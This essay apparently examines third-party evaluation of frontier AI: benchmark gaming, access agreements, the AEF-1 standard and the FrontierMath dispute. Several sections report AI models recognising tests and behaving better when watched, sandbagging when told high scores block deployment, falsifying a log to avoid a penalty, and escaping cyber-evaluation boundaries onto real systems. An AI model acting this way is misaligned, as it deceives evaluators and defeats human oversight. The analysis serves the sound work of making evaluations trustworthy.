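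That last objection is true but doesn't help Arena much, because a company exploits noise when it submits the luckier of two equally good versions. The programmer Simon Willison had a similar complaint about the site's first response, which said that Arena published a score only for the model a company released. A company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Even so, they agree that selection produces some bias, though they disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts.

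Arena's better argument is that the bias fades, but this doesn't apply to most safety evaluations. Users keep voting after a model's release, so new votes gradually outweigh the lucky ones. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena also planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. A safety evaluator often has a few days with a model before its release and then publishes, so no new results come in to correct a lucky score.

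Private testing also gave companies training material, because they could collect the prompts that users sent to their models. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one stage of a small model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate against another small model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. The model got better at the kind of prompt that Arena's users write but showed no sign of a broader gain.

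Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment still shows that a developer can raise a score by training on prompts of the right style. The developer may sometimes have the actual questions, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

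### When a developer wants a low score

A high score on an ordinary benchmark helps to sell a model, but a developer that games a test of dangerous abilities will try to lower the score. If a model does well on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer may have to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, and it can go ahead if the model does badly.

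On a test of dangerous capabilities, memorised answers would work against a developer that wants a low score. If a model with a true success rate of 50% has memorised a fifth of the answers, it will score 60% and look more dangerous than it is. The developer would instead train the model to refuse or fail leaked questions. If it did this for a fifth of the test's questions, the score would fall to 40%. The developer could also test several versions of the model and submit the lowest scorer. If ten versions each had a true success rate of 50% on a 100-question test, the lowest score would be about 42.3% on average.

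An accidental leak of answers makes a model look more dangerous by raising its score on a dangerous-capability test, while deliberate gaming lowers the score to make the model look safer. Ordinary safety training can also lower the score, without any intention to deceive, because the model refuses some of the questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report how many of their results were affected by refusals.

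Other tests check how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or lies to its overseers. Here the developer wants the model to behave well, and a leaked test can help the developer because the model can learn the right responses to those particular scenarios.

### Filtering the evaluator's prompts

Suppose a model answers 40% of dangerous questions. Its developer adds a filter that stops 75% of the evaluator's prompts but only 5% of equivalent prompts from real attackers. The evaluator would measure a rate of 40% × 0.25 = 10% and conclude that the filter had removed three quarters of the danger, even though the model would still answer 40% × 0.95 = 38% of real attackers' questions.

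None of the works cited in this section documents a developer doing this to a safety evaluator, so the threat is hypothetical for now. It is plausible, though, because carmakers have used defeat devices, software that made a car run cleaner when it detected an emissions test.

The filter has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A developer that knows the test questions, or just their usual style, could recognize them by their wording. But it may not need to read the prompts, because it issues the evaluator's login and can see which requests come from that account. Instead of openly blocking those requests, it could quietly send them to a weaker version of the model, as Brundage and colleagues say developers have done when their servers were overloaded.

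A similar gap could arise by accident. Developers need examples of harmful prompts to train their filters, and published safety tests are a convenient source. A filter trained on those tests would probably catch similar test prompts more reliably than real attackers' requests, because attackers have no reason to write like researchers.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether the activations of six openly available models differ between test prompts and ordinary chat messages. For each model, they built a simple detector from 16 pairs of prompts, with one version in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an evaluator. They then tried the detectors on questions from an honesty test and on real conversations. At each model's best layer, the detector rated a random test question as more test-like than a random chat message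 over 70% of the time.

The filter in the example above would have to do better than that. Its task would also be harder, because it would have to separate an evaluator's dangerous questions from an attacker's, whereas the honesty questions and chat messages differed in topic, style and length. But a developer building such a filter could use both the evaluator's account name and prompts.

### Models that recognise a test

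A model may also recognise for itself that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look better behaved than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of the evaluation's runs, the evaluator will find misbehaviour in 8% of all runs. Users whose requests never make it suspect a test will see misbehaviour in 10% of cases.

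A model may recognise a new test by its style even if none of the test items have leaked. Its training data can include published tests, papers on how evaluators work, and transcripts in which other models' output mentions that they might be being tested. A developer could also deliberately train the model to behave well in scenarios the evaluator is known to use.

In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of how this kind of awareness grew during the training of its o3 model. The company gave successive checkpoints alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a reason not to. In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Over the period studied, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

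This rise occurred while OpenAI was training the model to solve problems through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. This part of the training included no alignment scenarios, and o3's safety training had not begun, so the rise doesn't show that leaked tests make models more aware. OpenAI's explanation is that training encourages metagaming, its term for thinking about how a task is graded, because it can help a model earn rewards in many kinds of task. An evaluator could keep every test item secret and still face a model that had become more suspicious in this way.

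In many of the scenarios, OpenAI found that bad behaviour stayed at a similar high rate or became more common, so the rise doesn't show that awareness made o3 look safer either. A model can recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards. In earlier experiments with the finished o3, however, awareness did affect its rate of bad behaviour.

There is better evidence that training data can teach a model to suspect tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research reports that some of the alignment training done with OpenAI at least doubled evaluation awareness. That is closer to what would happen if a developer trained on an evaluator's scenarios, although this training was meant to make the model behave better.

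OLMo 3 can be studied in more detail because its training data and many of its checkpoints are public. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the checkpoints 444 prompts from safety tests, eight times each, in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, and had a language model flag any reasoning that mentioned a possible test. At the end of the first stage of training, about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned one. The rate was much higher in the next stage, where the model learned from example answers.

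Those answers came from another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the answers mentioned the possibility of a test, so OLMo had many examples to learn from. This is a sort of contamination, because the habit passed from one model to another through ordinary training data, though nobody added test items to improve a score.

A further stage, which trained OLMo to prefer some answers over others, lowered the rate. Bharadwaj and Kirk think this was because the preferred answers mentioned tests less often than the earlier examples. One reader of their post objected that the preferred answers still mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones, and so should have raised the rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate again, by about half on average. The model's answers from that stage aren't public, so it is harder to say why.

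The effect on a safety score may be small. Bharadwaj and Kirk built on an earlier study by the research company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, which found that the models' output mentioned a possible test in about 3 to 6% of runs. In those runs, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the most obviously harmful ones tend to produce both mentions of a test and refusals.

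*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 10 to 15% of the time in audits of its behaviour, up from 1 to 3% in earlier models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model referred to being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

These figures count only what a model writes. In the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, at least 93.9% of replies contained no sign of awareness, even though the models' activations distinguished tests from ordinary chat. The activation readings for a particular prompt also did little to predict whether the model would mention a test. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention one.

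In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that knows it is being tested might sandbag, or deliberately score low. OpenAI tested o3 for this by telling it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned about the evaluation more as training progressed. This increase disappeared when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. In the original version of the test, bad behaviour rose from 1.7% of runs at the end of the problem-solving training to 10.8% in the released o3. OpenAI had not asked for low scores, and the model didn't need to have seen the questions before.

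Apollo Research ran a similar test on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the model answered every question correctly even though it understood that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its deployment. But in 52% of the runs, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the runs where it had no reason to underperform. It may have answered honestly because it recognized the test. If so, its perfect score is weak evidence of what it would do in a test of dangerous abilities that it believed was real.

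## What do access agreements say, and who sets their terms?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that access agreements cover access, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. The paper is about evaluators who work inside a company, but remote testing raises the same issues.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 cover confidentiality and publication. They don't mention request limits, liability or termination, although the full contracts may. Evaluators' reports show how some of the other terms work in practice.

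### Scope and model version

A developer usually wants a narrow scope, which saves staff time and keeps the evaluator away from unrelated products, while the evaluator wants room to investigate unexpected findings. They often compromise by agreeing on which risk to test and letting the evaluator choose the method, as OpenAI does in what it calls independent evaluations.

The developer can also ask outsiders only to review its tests, not to run their own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it fine-tuned them for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outsiders to review its method and results, because few outside organisations have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed its process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why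 it had rejected the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that this kind of review can't catch mistakes that only appear when someone runs the tests.

The Forum's report describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, and doesn't set a standard. Developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a check of the company's own tests may be enough. A lighter check is reasonable in such cases because qualified experts are scarce, but the company decides how close its model is to the threshold, and it has commercial reasons to prefer a late or shallow test.

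Developers and evaluators also want different versions of the model. A developer prefers to provide a finished product, and may want to keep changing the model until release. An evaluator wants the version that customers will get, plus a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. OpenAI by default provides models that are "intended to be public or production-ready", and offers helpful-only versions and non-public information when it decides an evaluation requires them. The usual compromise is to provide several versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

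### Time and request limits

A developer wants the evaluation to end before the planned release, and the evaluator wants time to design new tests and repeat failed ones. In the 2026 cases described earlier, evaluators had between six and ten working days, so the developers' schedules seem to have taken priority.

A limit on requests per minute can restrict an evaluation as much as an early deadline. If an evaluator runs 100 agent tasks ten times each, and the agent sends 200 requests per run, the evaluation needs 200,000 requests. At 100 requests a minute, that takes about 33 hours. At ten a minute, it takes almost 14 days of continuous running, which would use up a window of ten business days and leave no time to repeat any of the work.

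An evaluator therefore needs the contract to guarantee a number of requests as well as set a closing date. The developer has a reason to resist, because at busy times a guarantee takes computing power away from customers. The very low limits that Brundage and colleagues reported suggest that some evaluators have gone without one. The same paper reports developers changing the model partway through, which is a reason to also require the developer to keep the version the same, or at least announce any change.

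### Payment

Evaluators need funding, but readers have less reason to trust a report if the company being tested paid for it. The usual compromise is a payment that doesn't depend on the result and a public statement of who paid.

METR refuses payment from developers, so it relies mainly on donations, which it can't accept from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew this access, METR's other work would become more expensive. Anthropic believes an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates, and free access on this scale comes close to such dependence.

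An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and suggests that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members. Under this arrangement, no developer would pay its own evaluator directly, but the industry would still fund the evaluations.

A fund doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, either. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected. This is slightly overstated, since the British and American governments have their own institutes that test AI. The Federation wants an independent body to handle funding and accreditation, the formal approval of evaluators as competent.

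### Confidentiality

Developers want a broad duty of secrecy. In the agreements OpenAI published, confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns about the company's business, products, customers, suppliers or research. The evaluator may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI. The evaluator's own work is confidential too, but another clause lets the evaluator use it for non-commercial research and teaching. The evaluator either keeps this right or gets it back from OpenAI by licence, which implies that OpenAI owns the work under some of the agreements.

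The duty of secrecy does not cover information that is public, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it properly received from someone else. An evaluator could therefore argue that the tests it wrote before signing are not OpenAI's secrets, though that would not settle what OpenAI may do with them. Another excerpt, apparently from a different form of agreement, ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures that a law or court requires.

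Evaluators want a narrower duty, and they have a stronger case for one if the developer trusts their security. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show they can handle sensitive access before they receive it, and to get only the information they need. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has examined its security controls at one point in time. METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff, rehearses difficult questions with them and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. A small new evaluator may struggle to afford all this.

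METR also requires its staff to base any comment about developers on public information alone. Staff may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at a type of task. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a particular ability, because a listener could take this as a hint about unreleased models. These limits mean the public hears less from some of the people who know most about these models.

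*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* raises the question of who controls the evaluator's notes. An agreement can set rules for storing, deleting or reviewing the notes, or for leaving them with a neutral party. The paper warns that too much control by the developer could make the assessment less independent, or make it seem so. In remote testing, the same applies to transcripts of the model's output, which the evaluator needs if anyone later challenges its results.

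### Review, redaction and publication

The developer wants to approve the report before anyone else sees it, while the evaluator wants final control over its own findings. Often the developer gets a formal right of approval and says it will use that right only to protect secrets and correct factual errors. METR described a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI explains its reviews in this way, but the contract wording is broader. The evaluator must submit its work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure, and the published clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI names several reports that evaluators published after review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Those reports show that OpenAI allows publication, but they can't show how many findings evaluators removed or softened to get approval.

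The restriction on disclosing the outputs of unreleased models depends on a model's status at the proposed date of publication, so an evaluator who waits until the launch has more freedom to quote the model's replies. However, each version and snapshot counts separately. The version without safeguards best shows what the model can do, but it may never be released, and under this wording its outputs would then stay confidential after the launch.

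Redaction raises a similar conflict, because a developer can use it to hide bad news as well as trade secrets. One compromise is to let an outsider read the full text and comment on the redactions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review (2026) covered the redactions in the public version. METR published two versions of the review, with an appendix explaining how they differ.

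Assessors can't always publish the evidence behind their conclusions. In one review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but couldn't publish the answers. Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this practice "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The assessor sees private evidence and publishes a conclusion, and readers have to trust the assessor's reasoning from one to the other. If the evidence must stay private, the alternative may be no outside opinion.

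The parties also have to agree when the evaluator can publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when attackers could use a finding to get past a safeguard. Limiting it to a fixed number of days would protect the developer's users without letting the developer postpone the report indefinitely.

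An evaluator with this sort of access can still publish serious criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, how it framed its questions, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

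### Liability and termination

A developer wants the evaluator to bear the cost if secrets leak or someone misuses the model. A non-profit evaluator could never pay for losing model weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, so it would want to limit what it could owe. It also wants the developer to promise not to sue over honest testing or publication. Evaluators routinely ask models for dangerous information and try to get past safeguards, which an ordinary customer's contract may forbid.

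Such a promise is called a safe harbour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends one, and Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for better legal protection of outside evaluators. A reasonable compromise would protect evaluators from liability only if they follow the agreed security rules. It isn't clear how often evaluators get a safe harbour, since OpenAI's excerpts don't cover liability.

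The excerpts also don't cover termination. A developer wants to be able to cut off access immediately, for example after a security breach. The evaluator wants advance notice and a reason, but it most needs the right to publish what it has already found. Without that right, a developer that expected bad results could end the engagement and treat the findings as confidential. The two demands are compatible, because a developer can stop further use of a model without suppressing a report on the earlier tests.

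### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to avoid negotiating each of these points from scratch. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and says Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed.

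Under the AEF-1 standard, evaluators should have sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, and control over their own analysis. Methods and results should be transparent, and sensitive information should be protected. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies each condition.

| Condition in AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| **Sufficient access and resources** | Tests versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. Also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. |
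| **Few conflicts of interest** | Charges some companies for the cost of the tests and takes no money from others, and states which in every public report. Allows no developer any organisational or financial control over its work. |
| **Control of the analysis** | Chooses its own methods, and controls the interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information. |
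| **Transparent methods and results** | Reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, what the results were, and how long it had access. |
| **Protection of sensitive information** | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property. Says whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. |

SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. It also publishes its own report alongside the company's where it can, to keep its findings in context. These rules are hard to reconcile with the published OpenAI clause, which requires OpenAI's written approval for everything. SecureBio has still tested several of OpenAI's models. Either OpenAI gave it better terms than those in the excerpts, or SecureBio relied on OpenAI to use its right of approval sparingly.

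The two sides disagree less about disclosing how an assessment was done. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the techniques used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. SecureBio publishes most of this information. Disclosure does a developer little harm, beyond some embarrassment if the resources were poor.

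AEF-1 doesn't bind developers. An evaluator can ask for AEF-1's conditions in a contract and can report afterwards which ones the developer met. For evaluators working inside companies, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out separate demands, including full editorial control.

### Criticism of AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued on 3 December that the standard has serious loopholes. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. Yet almost all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and Bak-Coleman found no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

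One loophole is that the checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. It leaves out someone who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant for 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist in another METR report, on OpenAI, didn't mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI.

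The first example is less damaging to METR than it sounds, because METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which would surely cover job talks. But a checklist is most useful when the evaluator is careless or reluctant, and such an evaluator could answer the employment question truthfully without mentioning the talks. Asking about the past four years and about job offers would prevent this omission with little extra effort.

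Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations treat ties to a competitor more strictly when they write medical guidelines. Experts with such ties can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

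Other criticisms concern the evaluators' relatives, friends and colleagues, and donors who may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection about future access is harder to answer. Bak-Coleman illustrates it with an invented evaluator who assesses a company run by his sister. She offers him a job during the evaluation, and he fears that if his report is unfavourable, he will lose the job and won't be invited to evaluate the company again. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this.

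People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post, of 28 November, by pointing him to AEF-1. That doesn't answer the point about future access, and a better checklist wouldn't either. Almost every evaluator hopes to test the next model, so almost every report would carry the same disclosure. Readers would learn that the pressure exists, but not whether it had changed the findings.

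### What can an evaluator bargain with?

Developers grant most access voluntarily. OpenAI signed agreements in November for assessors to work inside the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". A developer can usually decline to renew such an agreement, or choose a more accommodating evaluator for its next model.

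The evaluator's main asset is its credibility, because a favourable report helps a developer only if the public believes that the evaluator would have published an unfavourable one. A developer that insists on very restrictive terms therefore makes the report less useful to itself, provided readers find out about the terms. So evaluators have good reason to resist clauses that make the agreement itself confidential.

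An evaluator can also decline the work. SecureBio reserves the right to change or refuse an evaluation if its tests are not adequately protected against misuse. Refusing protects the evaluator's reputation and its tests but may leave the public with no outside assessment of the model. Threatening to refuse works best when the developer has no good alternative evaluator, as in a specialised field like biosecurity.

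The assessor's remaining option is to do the work and disclose that its access was poor. Buck describes a dilemma about whether the assessor should also lower the developer's score. If the assessor makes its best guess about what it couldn't see, a company that is doing surprisingly badly gains by hiding it. If the assessor assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the assessment as ill-informed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some staff at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

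The two approaches may give similar results, because a careful best guess already includes a penalty for secrecy. Suppose companies' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the assessor gives every company that reveals nothing the average score of 5. Companies below 5 then do better by staying silent. But those silent companies average only 2.5, so an assessor that accounted for this would lower its guess to 2.5. Companies between 2.5 and 5 would then do better by opening up, and repeating the reasoning pushes the score for silence towards zero. The penalty should be smaller if companies have innocent reasons for silence, such as not wanting to describe their defences to attackers.

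A commenter on Buck's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and, in the commenter's account, stayed quiet about its fraud because it couldn't afford to lose the client. Buck found the tension "pretty concerning", but replied that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI developers and that losing them would not threaten its existence. The pressure is probably greater on an organisation whose main work is testing unreleased models, because it can't do that work without access, even if it takes no fees.

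METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave it deeper access than before. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. But one case can't show how other developers would react, or whether METR would have been harsher if it had no access to lose. Anthropic may also have granted the access because it wanted a critic whose approval people would believe.

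Longer contracts would reduce the pressure more directly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on how evaluators get their access and computing power, as well as on the evaluators themselves. It recommends multi-year access, with the duration and renewal terms written down and available to every participant. Kenya had access only through an international exercise on testing AI agents, and the public record doesn't give its duration or renewal terms. If a developer promised an evaluator access to its next three models, the evaluator could write a harsh report on the first without losing access to the other two. The pressure would return as the contract neared its end, unless someone other than the developer decided whether to renew it.

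## Which contract terms stop a developer from training or screening on the test?

The published terms of access agreements mostly restrict the evaluator. The excerpts that OpenAI released let the evaluator use what it learns only for its work for OpenAI, but they don't limit what OpenAI may do with the tests it sees. The full contracts may contain such a limit. The Frontier Model Forum also expects assessors to follow strict rules on handling data, and its report describes no matching duty for developers.

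SecureBio bars developers from training on any part of its evaluations. For the private tests it runs, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only summary statistics, so that a developer can't see which tasks its model failed and work on those. It also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the other tasks.

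SecureBio says these procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a firm broke its contract. This claim is more convincing for the answer keys, which never leave SecureBio, than for the questions. A developer could save the questions from its logs and pay biologists to answer them, and only the contract forbids that.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over such terms concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that included a note thanking OpenAI for its support.

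In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, many without knowing who was paying. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors, while OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

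Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the test, or that OpenAI had access to it, until around the launch of o3. He also said that Epoch and OpenAI had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access to train o3.

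Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission to disclose this before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted it should have done so more systematically.

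Epoch's accounts of the holdout set also differed. Besiroglu's reply implied that the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. In its clarification, Epoch said it was finalising a set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

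The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this holdout an illusion because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. He is right that withholding the solutions wouldn't stop a determined company, since even the hardest problems take a specialist only a few days. But withholding them does help prevent accidents, because a file of solutions can slip into training data unnoticed.

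Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. But Epoch later tested OpenAI's models itself, and its results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or that the results may have differed because OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch used a later set of 290.

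The arrangements later improved. Epoch added Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard problems. Of the 48 it kept private, it withheld the questions and solutions for 20 from OpenAI, which has the other 28. OpenAI has all 290 private questions in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch now publishes this split alongside results for OpenAI's models. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment and did not sign a non-disclosure agreement.

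The Tier 4 results give no sign that OpenAI trained on the problems it had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems available to OpenAI (18%) and 10 of the 20 held back (50%). Training on the available problems should have produced the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the available problems and 55% of those held back. In the main set, it did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52%) than on the others (42%), but neither this gap nor its Tier 4 gap was statistically significant. The held-back Tier 4 problems may simply be easier. These results also concern later models, so they don't explain how o3 scored 25% before the holdout set was ready.

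Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent the 20 secret questions to OpenAI's servers. After that, keeping the questions secret depended on what OpenAI did with its logs.

Epoch AI has since tried a different approach, with a public benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. No model whose training data ends before then can have memorised a solution. As solutions appear, Epoch can exclude any problem solved before a given model's training data ends. Few safety tests could work this way, because the evaluator usually needs to know what a dangerous answer looks like to mark one.

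### What a ban needs to cover

"OpenAI will not train on FrontierMath" sounds clear, but a contract has to define both the test and the training.

The contract should define the test to include the model's outputs and derived data, as well as the questions and answer keys, so that the ban covers them all. When an agent works on a task, the transcript contains the task and often a correct solution. Developers commonly train new models on the successful work of earlier ones, so a developer could train on the test without opening the evaluator's files. Derived data includes paraphrases, translations, and new questions that a language model writes after seeing the originals. Training on these altered questions can also inflate a score.

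The ban should apply to contractors and related companies. It should also continue after the contract ends, because an evaluator usually reuses its test on the next model, which is when a developer would gain most from having trained on it.

A contract that bans only training on the test questions still allows the developer to screen with them. The developer could use the questions to pick whichever of several model versions happens to score best, or to tune a filter that works better on the test than on real attackers. A separate clause should forbid both uses, along with any special treatment of the evaluator's account.

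Several of the LessWrong commenters thought this gap mattered more than training on the test. One pointed out that a score for the finished model only measures a company's progress, while scores for many small models and checkpoints help it improve its models. For example, a team might compare two ways of training and keep the one that did better on FrontierMath. The test would then have influenced the model even though no FrontierMath problem was in the training data.

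A ban on screening can't forbid every decision based on the result, because the main purpose of a safety test is to help a developer decide whether to release a model. The contract could require the developer to name its release candidate before testing begins, but let it delay or restrict that version based on the result. If the developer later submits another version, the evaluator could report both scores. Readers could then judge whether the developer had kept submitting versions until one scored well.

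### Logs and the people who can read them

If the developer stores no test prompts, nobody can later train on them or use them to tune a filter. The AI Security Institute wants such guarantees, but an evaluator has no good way to check them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that evaluators might one day use cryptography to prove that a developer isn't logging their prompts, but in 2025 they knew of no work on this.

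An evaluator can avoid the developer's servers if the model is openly published. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". So many requests failed that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. Evaluators of closed models don't usually have this option.

One LessWrong commenter thought OpenAI probably wouldn't search its logs for test questions, because of the bad publicity, its own privacy rules, and the risk that uncomfortable employees might become whistleblowers. The commenter put the odds that it wouldn't at 2 to 1 or better, though with less confidence than before, which is not very reassuring for a test that took years of expert work.

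Developers also have good reasons to keep logs, such as noticing when a test goes wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries and reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Irregular. In response, OpenAI planned to review how it agrees on monitoring and stopping conditions with evaluators.

These incidents show that someone needs to watch such tests, but they don't show that the developer has to do it. The Institute's own security monitoring caught the problem, and the Institute contained it within about an hour. OpenAI learned of both incidents from the evaluators. But the Institute didn't notice the activity until three days after the evaluation began, and a second observer might have seen it sooner.

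Developers also worry about theft. If someone stole an evaluator's login, records of unusual use could expose it.

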